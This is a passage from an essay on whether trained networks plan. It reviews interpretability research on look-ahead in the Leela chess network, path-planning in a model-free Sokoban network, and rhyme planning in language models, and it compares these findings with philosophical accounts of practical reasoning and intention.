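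Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's square from the activations. The probe was right in 92 per cent of puzzles it had not seen in training, while similar probes on a copy of the network with random weights were right in 15 per cent. The 92 per cent figure applies only to puzzles that have one clear line and that Leela solves, and it would presumably be lower in ordinary positions.

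These experiments combine probes with interventions, and unlike the earlier experiments on the Othello network, they concern a position not yet on the board. They therefore come close to showing what an if-then calculation requires, but the interventions mostly damaged the network's preference for the correct move. A more decisive experiment would be to write a different third move into the activations and correctly predict which first move the network would then prefer.

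### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also looked for the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could find them, but were less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move they did only slightly better than probes on a random network. Interventions on the fifth move's square often affected the first move. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth because the opponent makes every second move, seems to be about the limit of what the network can use.

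Cruz found a rough pattern in when the head in the twelfth layer again played a part. It was most active when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player's next move landed elsewhere, as in the sacrifice on g6. It was least active when the player recaptured. The same pattern tended to hold for the first three moves of a line, the middle three and the last three. But this head mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, and a neighbouring head mattered more in other lines.

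Neither study found a direct role for the opponent's replies. Cruz's probes could locate the replies, but tampering with the squares where only the opponent would move had little effect on Leela's choice. Minimax, by contrast, depends on the opponent's replies as much as on the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, which is plausible because they selected the puzzles partly for having obvious replies. The studies therefore reveal little about how the network handles an opponent who has several good replies.

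Cruz also examined puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, each move led to a predictable reply and follow-up, and the four squares involved were all different. About 600 of more than four million Lichess puzzles met all his conditions. In these, tampering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

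### The heuristics explanation

The main rival explanation is that networks like Leela use a very large collection of heuristics, which are simple rules about what is on the board now, and do not look ahead. One such rule might favour any knight move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. With enough of these rules and a way to add up their outputs, a network might play well without representing any future position.

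The best-known example is Othello-GPT, the network that keeps a usable record of the board in its activations. Millière and Buckner report that it seems to compute this record with a "bag of heuristics", many separate and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined result is nearly always right, rather than by one consistent procedure. Researchers who analysed the network in 2024 found one unit that responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and discs already stand on B4 and C4. The unit then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. It also applies only to those squares, so the same arrangement elsewhere on the board needs another rule. In later layers the researchers found 610 units that each detect, almost without error, patterns that make a particular move legal. They could not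 rule out that the network had also learned a compact method.

However, look-ahead would not have helped Othello-GPT, because it was trained on games of random legal moves to predict which moves were legal, not which would win. Leela, by contrast, was trained to match the results of a search. Othello-GPT therefore shows that a network can perform impressively with a bag of heuristics, but it is weak evidence that Leela works that way.

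The probe's 92 per cent accuracy and the importance of the third move's square do not rule out the possibility that Leela uses heuristics. Suppose one rule marks any square from which a rook could attack a cornered king, and another favours a knight sacrifice beside the king whenever some square has such a mark. Both rules are about the present board, yet a probe could read h4 from the mark, and tampering with h4 would erase the mark and weaken the knight move. Cruz also found differences between kinds of position, and between lines that end in checkmate and lines that don't, which are about what one would expect from a collection of specialised rules. He accepts that he cannot tell whether the network is planning or matching patterns in a sophisticated way.

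Other findings are harder to explain as heuristics. The connection in the twelfth layer works between whichever squares the first and third moves use, whereas the Othello rule works only for A4 and its neighbours. The same mechanism also handles later moves in a line, which would be a surprising coincidence if the network had learned a separate rule for each case. The experiment with the rook heads suggests that Leela's choice depends on what a rook would attack from a square it does not yet occupy. An extra heuristic added to cover this would still be a small if-then calculation if it represented the result of a possible move and favoured the first move because of that result, since the definition does not require the calculation to be general or elegant.

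### Correct lines that the network rejects

Leela contains both look-ahead and preferences that can override it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move the network would choose if its computation stopped there. Early layers favour greedy captures, and later ones favour checks and then more subtle moves. Using filters like Jenner's, they collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not.

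Look-ahead still worked in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments, the third move's square still mattered, the connection in the twelfth layer still carried information, and probes could still find the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. But in 68.3 per cent of the puzzles the network finally preferred a quiet move, usually to a sacrifice. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety, which would be sensible in most games. They adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This resembles what happened with the overtrained rats, which became sensitive to devaluation again when experimenters switched off a small region of the brain. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, however, the adjusted network solved 519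 more but failed 129 that it had previously got right.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1 per cent of its weight to the correct move, so the network had not simply learned to match its training targets either.

In a forgotten puzzle, the network represents a winning line, which adds some support to the right move. But other factors lead it to play a different move, so its choice does not come from an if-then calculation. Even when look-ahead is found inside a network, then, whether a particular move came from it has to be shown for that move.

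### One line or several

Even where look-ahead determines the move, it might follow only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues use "search" only for comparing several lines, and they did not test whether the network does this. One line is enough for a player who sees that a knight sacrifice forces checkmate, because no other move could turn out better. Following that line still counts as an if-then calculation. But if the line only wins a pawn, she also needs to know whether another move wins a rook.

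Cruz's positions with two good moves are the nearest thing to evidence that Leela makes such comparisons. Tampering with the later part of one line made the first move of the other more likely. But the probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to one, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the rest more likely. The result supports the view that the network looks ahead along both lines, but doesn't show that it weighs one outcome against the other.

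Minimax also works out each line separately and compares the lines only at the end, when it picks the highest number. Its numbers measure how good the outcomes are, whereas the numbers Leela uses to rank moves seem to measure something more mixed. Leela's network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move Leela ranked first. So the network could rate the two outcomes correctly, when given the positions, and still rank the moves wrongly. Its look-ahead supplies Fodor's third step, a prediction of what a move would lead to, in at least some positions. Nobody has yet shown that it performs the fourth, which is to rank the moves by the worth of what they lead to.

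## A Sokoban-playing network: a plan formed without a planning module

Leela's policy network learned from the results of a search that programmers had written, so any look-ahead inside it may be a copy of that search. A smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned from rewards alone, with no search to copy, yet researchers have found plans inside it and worked out in some detail how it makes them.

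In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid of walls and floor and pushes boxes onto target squares. She cannot pull a box, so if she pushes one into a corner that is not a target, she can never get it out. Other mistakes are harder to foresee. Suppose a corridor has a target on its entrance square and a box beside it, with a second box and a second target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the entrance square would fill a target, but it would also block the corridor and stop her from reaching the second box. She should instead push the first box out of the way and go in.

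Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and it lost a little for every step. The training was model-free, and the network had no built-in simulator or search routine. It has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. These numbers carry over from one move to the next.

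Guez and colleagues judged whether the network was planning by its behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. The network solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while a rival design with a built-in way of simulating future moves solved 84 per cent. A copy trained on only 10,000 levels did just 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. To test the effect of extra time, the researchers made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it continued computing on the same board. This improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent.

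An instrumentalist could stop there, since treating the network as a planner predicts all three results. But a large set of rules of thumb might also produce better answers after more rounds of computation, so a realist has to examine the network's internal workings.

### Walking in circles

For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a new copy of the network, with about 1.3 million weights, and studied what it gained from the extra time. It solved some levels only if it first stood still for six steps. Without those steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the network as greedy by default.

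The network also gains time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to stand still for six steps first, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. They also trained copies that lost fewer points for standing still than for walking, and these copies replaced much of their circling with standing still.

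Walking in circles gives the network more time to compute, so it can be described as a means to an end, but nothing in these experiments suggests that the network represents what the circling will do for it. Levels in which it circled presumably ended in more reward during training, which would be enough to make circling a cached policy. There is much better evidence of planning in what the network computes while it circles.

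### Reading the plan and rewriting it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. The network must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

To look for such sequences, they trained two kinds of probe. One predicts whether the player will step onto a given square again and from which side, and the other predicts whether the player will push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe uses only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, but it does far better than a probe that uses the picture of the board. The researchers drew the predictions as arrows, which mostly formed routes from boxes to targets, though often with an arrow missing or wrong. A similar probe in the 2024 study predicted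 box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

The arrows also change before the player acts on them. In one level, the first route took a box through a corridor where the player could not have got behind it to push. Over the next few steps, the arrows shifted to a longer route that would work. In other levels, two routes led to the same target until one switched to another target. The network drew routes even after the experimenters removed the player from the board. When they added a wall across a route during play, the network drew a new one, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept to the longer route.

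These are chosen examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured the effect of thinking time on 80 levels like the one with the blocked corridor, varying the corridor's length. The network solved at least half of the levels without extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. The probes suggest that longer corridors take more steps because a path grows back from the far box towards the entrance, and the arrow that would have pushed the first box into the entrance changes direction when the path arrives.

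The researchers then tried to write a different plan into the network. This kind of experiment has not yet been done on Leela. They built 25 levels in which the player could take a short path or a long one, and rotated and reflected each to make eight versions. The network normally takes the short path. On the squares of that path, the researchers added the activation pattern that the probe associated with "never", and on the first square of the long path they added the pattern for stepping onto it. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long path and solved the level in 98.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of a similar size. In another 200 levels, they redirected a box in the same way and succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.1 per cent for random patterns. They had written in only the start of the long route, and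 in the examples they give, the network filled in the rest.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a harder version in 2024, on difficult levels not designed for the test. They changed the planned direction of a box at one square, and the network pushed it that way in 49.3 per cent of cases. The network tended not to make pushes that would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. If they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

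Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave the trained network to a group of AI research agents without internet access and asked whether it forms plans. The experimenters had divided the 2025 paper into 11 findings, and the agents recovered 8.33 of them on average. They did better at finding the plans with probes than at altering them. This rough replication gives modest support to the 2025 paper, because the question suggested what to look for and the models behind the agents may have come across the paper in training.

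### How a path grows

Probes can show that the network has a plan, but not how it makes one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined each of the network's 96 channels and found that 59 store planned moves. They call these path channels. In a path channel for "right", a high number on a square means a box on that square will go right.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The researchers could also change the network's next move by editing the channels directly. For the channels that store box movements, this worked in 86.3 per cent of cases.

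The network builds a plan with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Suppose five squares in a row are numbered 1 to 5, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The player has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, the network proceeds like this:

1. It starts paths at the boxes and the targets. (The "right" channel becomes active on square 1, next to the box's way out, and on square 4, from which a push would reach the target.)
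2. It extends each path by a square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. (Squares 2 and 3 become active, and the two halves meet.) The weights for going straight on are larger than the weights for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. It stops paths at walls and targets by adding negative numbers there.
4. If a path runs into a dead end, the negative number spreads back along it and wipes out the last few squares. Another path can then grow from an earlier junction.
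5. If two directions compete for the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.
6. It copies the box's path into the channels for the player's own movements, reads off the move at the player's square and makes it. Then it deletes that move from the plan.

Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel, where it does not compete with the earlier one, and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has left the square.

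Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by interfering with them. In one level, a path growing back from the target reached a junction, went straight on and hit a wall. Normally the negative number at the wall would have spread back and let the other branch take over. When the researchers made that number positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. In another level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

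### A plan for a larger board

Researchers trained the network only on 10-by-10 boards. Its last stage, which turns the plan into a move, works only on boards of that size, but researchers can replace it with simple probes and run the rest of the network on larger boards. Each extension of the plan was a little weaker than the one before, which hardly matters on a small board. On a 40-by-40 level, however, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed.

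If that was the problem, stronger connections should help. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the path channels by 1.2, and the network's plans then reached far enough to solve the level. On zigzag levels, the same change raised the largest size the network could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. But larger factors could make things worse. At 1.4, the plan on the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere became chaotic.

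This is good evidence that the network has not merely stored responses to the kinds of board it was trained on. A stored response to a small board would be of little use on one with sixteen times the area, and there would be no reason for a one-fifth increase in the weights to make it useful. A procedure that extends a path one square at a time would behave as the network does.

### Fodor's steps in the network

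Much of Fodor's model of considered action has a counterpart in the network. The network represents the present board and future pushes, including many that the player never makes because the network abandons the route. Its kernels supply the hypotheticals. The kernel that extends a path to the right in effect encodes that a box pushed right moves one square to the right, and the negative numbers at walls rule out impossible pushes. These hypotheticals don't need probabilities, because the same push on the same board always has the same result.

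It is less clear that the network ranks outcomes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. The later work found competing routes active at the same time and a mechanism for choosing between them. But that mechanism compares how strongly the routes are active, which need not correspond to how good they are.

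One experiment tested whether the network compares the lengths of routes or takes whichever connects first. The researchers wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's channels, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter one. The network usually takes short routes because they connect sooner, so its method is more like a race than a comparison. A person who takes the first route she finds to the station still chooses it because it leads there, but she has not compared it with the others.

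The network's representation of its end is also limited. Eight channels mainly mark where the targets are, but targets matter to the plan only because the weights start paths there. The training procedure uses a second output, an estimate of the reward still to come, but this output does not feed back into the choice of moves. There is also no obvious way to run the psychologists' devaluation test. After training, the network receives only the board and no rewards, so an experimenter cannot signal that a target has become worthless. Deleting the target from the board would change the facts, not the worth of the outcome.

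Even so, I think the network performs an if-then calculation. It represents both a push and where that push would lead, and it chooses the push because the push is part of a route that reaches a target. When the experimenters falsified the network's information about what lay along a route, the plan changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than we have for Leela.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term in AI safety research for a trained system that has learned to pursue goals through reasoning of its own. They treat the strength of a path as a value that the network has learned. They point out that this value differs from the reward used in training, because the reward includes a penalty for every step, while a path's strength doesn't depend on its length. The network does seem to reason its way to something, but "optimiser" is harder to justify.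 The word suggests a system that weighs how good the results would be, and the evidence is weakest for that part of Fodor's model.

### One game and one design

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and found the same kinds of channels and kernels in them, so the algorithm doesn't depend on one particular training run. The player sometimes switches between boxes halfway through, apparently to save walking, but the researchers can't say how the network decides when to switch. Moving the player by one square can also change which plan the network follows, for no evident reason.

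These findings may not apply to other designs. Every channel in this network is a map of the board, and its kernels treat all squares alike. Nobody programmed the network to plan, but this layout makes it easy for it to learn to draw a path one square at a time. In tests by Guez and colleagues, a recurrent network without such maps solved only 74 per cent of the levels. Sokoban also suits this method, because boxes and targets are obvious starting points for paths.

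Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that has no memory from one move to the next, and preliminary evidence in a recurrent network that plays a simplified Pac-Man. Both games take place on small grids, and Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The Sokoban network does establish that model-free training can produce a system that works out what its moves would lead to. A language model, though, has no board on which researchers could expect to see a path growing.

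## Language models writing rhymed couplets: choosing words for the sake of a later word

A rhymed couplet gives researchers something definite to look for inside a language model. If the first line is "She filled the pot and made the tea", the second has to finish with a word that rhymes with "tea", so researchers know roughly what that word will be, and where it will come, before the model starts the line. Writing that word is the end, and the earlier words in the line can be means to it.

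A writer who thinks only about the next word may get stuck. After "then put the biscuits on a", the words that make sense are "plate" and "tray", and neither rhymes with the first line. If the writer chooses "sea" in advance, they can write "and drank it looking out to sea", using "looking out to" to lead naturally to "sea". A language model could work in either way. It cannot change earlier tokens, but attention heads carry information from its activations at those tokens to later ones. So if it chose a rhyme at the end of the first line, that choice could influence the whole second line.

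Rhyme also lets experimenters change the end while leaving almost everything else alone. They can push a model towards a different last word and see whether the middle of the line changes to suit it.

### The rabbit and the habit

In 2025, Anthropic published studies of ten kinds of behaviour in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise, writing most of the line and then picking a final word that made sense and rhymed.

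To find out, they trained a second network to represent Haiku's activations as a large set of features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and each ideally responds to a single concept. The researchers then worked backwards from "rabbit" to the features that contributed to it. Some of the most important were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit".

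When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model was much more likely to end with another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because "powerful" can describe a habit but "starving" hardly can. The researchers also worked backwards from the word "like" in the original line and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted features usually active before a comparison.

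The researchers also replaced the planned word with an unrelated one. One couplet began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model normally followed it with "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they injected a "green" feature from another poem at the line break, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When they injected "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with "light", but each makes sense and leads naturally to its last word. Across 25 random poems, the model ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of them. In the carrot poem, the researchers tried the same kind of intervention at other tokens, and it worked only at the line break.

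In the chess experiments on Leela, researchers mostly damaged the network's preference for the correct move. In the couplet experiments, researchers replaced the planned word with a different one, and the model chose different words to lead up to it. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Haiku is proprietary.

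### Forward and backward planning

Maar and colleagues divide this kind of planning into two parts. In forward planning, a model forms an early representation of a word it will produce later. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the same terms but define both by what the representation causes. The representation must cause the model to produce both the later word and wording that prepares for it.

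A model can represent a word before writing it without choosing the earlier words for the sake of that word. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so it does not write "is" for the sake of "Austin".

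People can also have an end without yet doing anything about it. A woman who has decided to have tea at six and reads the newspaper until then has an end, but reading the newspaper is not a means to it. Filling the kettle because she wants tea is. Forward planning by itself is like her decision to have tea. Only backward planning is like filling the kettle, because the model then writes one word in order to be able to write another.

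An intervention that changes the words in the middle of a line shows backward planning only if the new words make the new ending easier to reach. Almost any disturbance of a network's activations could change the words in the middle.

### Changing the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. They used a simpler intervention than Anthropic's, called steering. To turn a rhyme with "brick" into a rhyme with "pain", they recorded a model's activations at the end of 85 first lines with each rhyme and computed

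v = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines).

They then added v to the model's activations at a single token of a new poem, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. One first line was "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma 2 9B normally continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick", but with v added it favoured "enduring sun and rain". All but two of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, and those two rhymed badly even without v.

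To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues hid the rhyme from the model:

1. They let a model complete a couplet.
2. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second. (What remains is "And stood for years, enduring every".)
3. They asked the model for the missing word.

The model no longer has access to "brick". If it still tends to write "trick" or another word with that rhyme, the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely. All 23 models restored the rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered a line towards a new rhyme, the models restored the new rhyme at close to the usual rate.

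They found something similar in answers to questions. A model about to answer "an eye" has to write "an" before "eye". When they steered models from an answer beginning with a vowel towards one beginning with a consonant, all 23 models used "an" less and "a" more. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal among language models, though weaker in small ones.

### Qwen models that remember the rhyme late

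Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, and found backward planning in much the same situation. The largest model usually completed "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". Features for "accountant" were active before it wrote "an", and when the researchers set these features to zero, it chose "an" less often. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The models in between often wrote "a" too, but did much better when the researchers multiplied their "accountant" features by five.

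Hanna and Ameisen report that the models also choose between "is" and "are" according to a number they have yet to write, as in "there is 1 dog left". This answers a possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and so doesn't need to plan, because "is 1 dog" is not plausibly a single word. They also found that strengthening the "accountant" features helped much less when they froze the model's other features, so the effect seems to pass through intermediate features for "a" or "an".

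Their results for couplets were different. Asked to follow "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began this line. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry became active, and the model used them to retrieve the sound it had to match from the first line.

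The researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. The middle of the line also changed, but the new wording did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers gave a model the old and new lines without their last words, and steered it towards the new rhyme each time, it was equally likely to produce that rhyme after either line.

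The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active in the largest model just before a phrase such as "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features while models were continuing children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading to the word, and larger models did so more often.

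Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model needs a different way of preparing for a word in each kind of context. Ordinary training also does little to encourage it. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues from the correct word. Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

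### Information at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text models keep information about the rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the next line. The rhyme came about eight tokens later on average. In ordinary prose, similar probes predicted a token that far ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency.

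However, a probe can read information that a model doesn't use, so Ma and Rui also tried activation patching. They took the activations at one position from a run on a line ending in "fear" and put them into a run on the same line ending in "fright". In a successful case, the model continued "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". When they replaced the activations in every layer at the line break, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 67 per cent of the time. The other models switched at most 7 per cent of the time, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did so 2 per cent of the time. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line worked in nearly every model.

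In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break around the thirtieth of its 62 layers, mostly through five attention heads. When the researchers changed only what these heads carried from the last word, the model switched rhymes 57 per cent of the time, almost as often as when they replaced everything at the line break in the most effective single layer (63 per cent). They used only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions of each, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference between this model and the others is too large to be due to chance.

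| Study | Models | Intervention | Effect on the last word | Did earlier words lead to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion weights | Adding an average difference at one token | New rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes | Yes, more than chance in every model |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5 Qwen-3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion | Weakening and strengthening rhyme features | New rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models | Little sign of it in couplets |
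| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Replacing activations with those from another line | At the line break, 67% in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% elsewhere | Not tested |

### How far the studies conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate results at the line break from results at the last word before it. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word, but only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B responded strongly at the line break. Ma and Rui got the same result for Gemma-3-27B and did not test Gemma 2.

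Changing the activations at the first line's last word is weaker evidence of planning than changing them at the line break. A model that writes the second line without choosing a rhyme in advance still has to use the first line's ending when it reaches the rhyme. If an experimenter has overwritten "fright" with "fear", the model will rhyme with "fear". The intervention is then much like editing the poem, and it doesn't show that the model had selected a rhyme any earlier. The line break has no sound of its own, so any information there about the rhyme must have come from somewhere else. A model could still store the sound "-ear" at the line break without having selected "appear". In Haiku, however, the researchers found features for particular words.

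Hanna and Ameisen's account of the Qwen models fits Ma and Rui's results well. A model that retrieves the rhyme from the first line when it nears the end of the second would be affected by changes at the first line's last word but not by changes at the line break. Even in Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carry most of the rhyme information can attend back throughout the second line, but they usually have an effect only towards its end.

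The conflict over backward planning is harder to resolve, because both Maar's study and Hanna and Ameisen's included Qwen-3 models. But the two tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed only the last word, and after "enduring sun and" almost any reader would supply "rain". A model could therefore do well on their test by preparing for the rhyme only two or three words ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen did see signs of such short-range planning. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word. That steering might produce a rhyme even after badly chosen words, so their test could miss a modest amount of preparation.

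Maar's test may also have a flaw. Lines that end in "rain" or "pain" are presumably more often about bad weather and suffering than lines that end in "trick", so the average difference between the two groups may partly reflect subject matter as well as sound. A steered line might then favour "rain" because it is about the weather, without the model having chosen any word for the sake of the rhyme.

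On this evidence, even small models can keep track of a rhyme, and many choose the last few words of a line to suit it. The claim that a model shapes a whole line around a word chosen in advance has good support only for Haiku, and only in some poems. All these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improve with model size, so newer models may well plan further ahead.

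### Whether "like" is a means to "rabbit"

Some critics doubt that a language model could plan at all without writing the plan down. Maar and colleagues quote an argument by Subbarao Kambhampati and others that a system that takes constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Some problems must indeed be too long for a single forward pass, but finding a rhyme for "grab it" and a phrase that leads up to it may not need much computation. Maar and colleagues add that people plan ahead when they speak, though their general ability to plan is also limited.

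Haiku's choice of "like" comes closer to an if-then calculation than anything in the other couplet studies. The model represents a possible ending and chooses an earlier word because of it. It is unclear whether the model also represents the earlier word as leading to the ending. In the tracing, "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons. This link might work like the table in the General Problem Solver, which listed the operations that would reduce a given difference. But "like a" often comes before the name of an animal, and training may have stored only that association. The model would then be following a cached policy with the planned word as one of its inputs.

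The injected words give some evidence against a simple stored association. The model reached "rabbit" through "the path of a lone white" in one poem and "Who loved to chat like a" in another, depending on how the poem began. Ward (2026) argues that we should call the states that shape what a system does "representations" because they help explain how the system achieves a particular outcome under varying conditions. The "rabbit" features seem to do this. But language models are best at fitting phrases to their surroundings, so the variety may come from that general ability. A better test would be to block the usual route, for example by forbidding comparisons in the poem, and check whether the model still ends the line with "rabbit".

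### Are planned words like intentions?

The philosopher Iwan Williams, of the University of Copenhagen, has compared these planned words with human intentions, using five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. He discusses his paper in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, and the abstract on PhilPeople's page *Iwan Williams* describes the result as mixed. Two of the properties are that intentions can be about the next second or next summer, and that they can be detailed or vague. Williams thinks that representations in language models show some of this variety. The other three properties, directive function, planning and commitment, raise more difficulties.

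Directive function separates intentions from beliefs. A belief that there is beer in the fridge should change to fit what is in the fridge, whereas an intention to put beer there should lead someone to change what is in it. The "rabbit" features look directive, since they help to bring about the word they represent. Williams finds the same directive role in function vectors, which represent tasks. For example, when a model has seen "rich, poor, young, old", it forms a vector for giving opposites. If researchers insert this vector while the model processes only the word "common", the model answers "rare".

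But some philosophers hold that a thing's function depends on its history. On this view, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word in texts that people have written. A "rabbit" feature might have developed because it helped the model predict how other writers' lines would end, in which case its original function was closer to that of a belief. Training in which the model generates its own text could give the feature a directive function in the historical sense too. So Williams thinks the answer may differ from one model to another.

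He finds the case for planning fairly strong. People who intend an end also form intentions about the means, and an intention rules out plans that conflict with it. In the carrot poem, the need to rhyme with "it" activates "rabbit" and "habit" as ways to meet that need, and "rabbit" then constrains the words that come before it.

The resemblance is weakest when it comes to commitment. According to Michael Bratman, whose work Williams draws on, an intention settles a question. Someone may want both to meet a friend for lunch and to leave town for the day, but it would be irrational to intend both. At the end of the first line, however, Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and both influence what follows. Williams says that because a random draw picks each token, the model might end the poem with "rabbit" on seven attempts out of ten and with something else on the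 rest. He allows that researchers may yet find another state that settles the question, but he suspects that models hardly need one, because a bias towards one outcome is usually good enough.

The Sokoban network comes closer to settling on one option itself, since its competing routes suppress each other until only the stronger remains. Haiku's ending is largely settled by the words already on the page. Once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving", the word "habit" no longer fits, and the model cannot change the earlier words. Philosophers who think that practical reasoning concludes in an action could accept the finished line as the conclusion. Those who think that it concludes in an intention need a state that settles the ending in advance, but the "rabbit" features only make one ending more likely.

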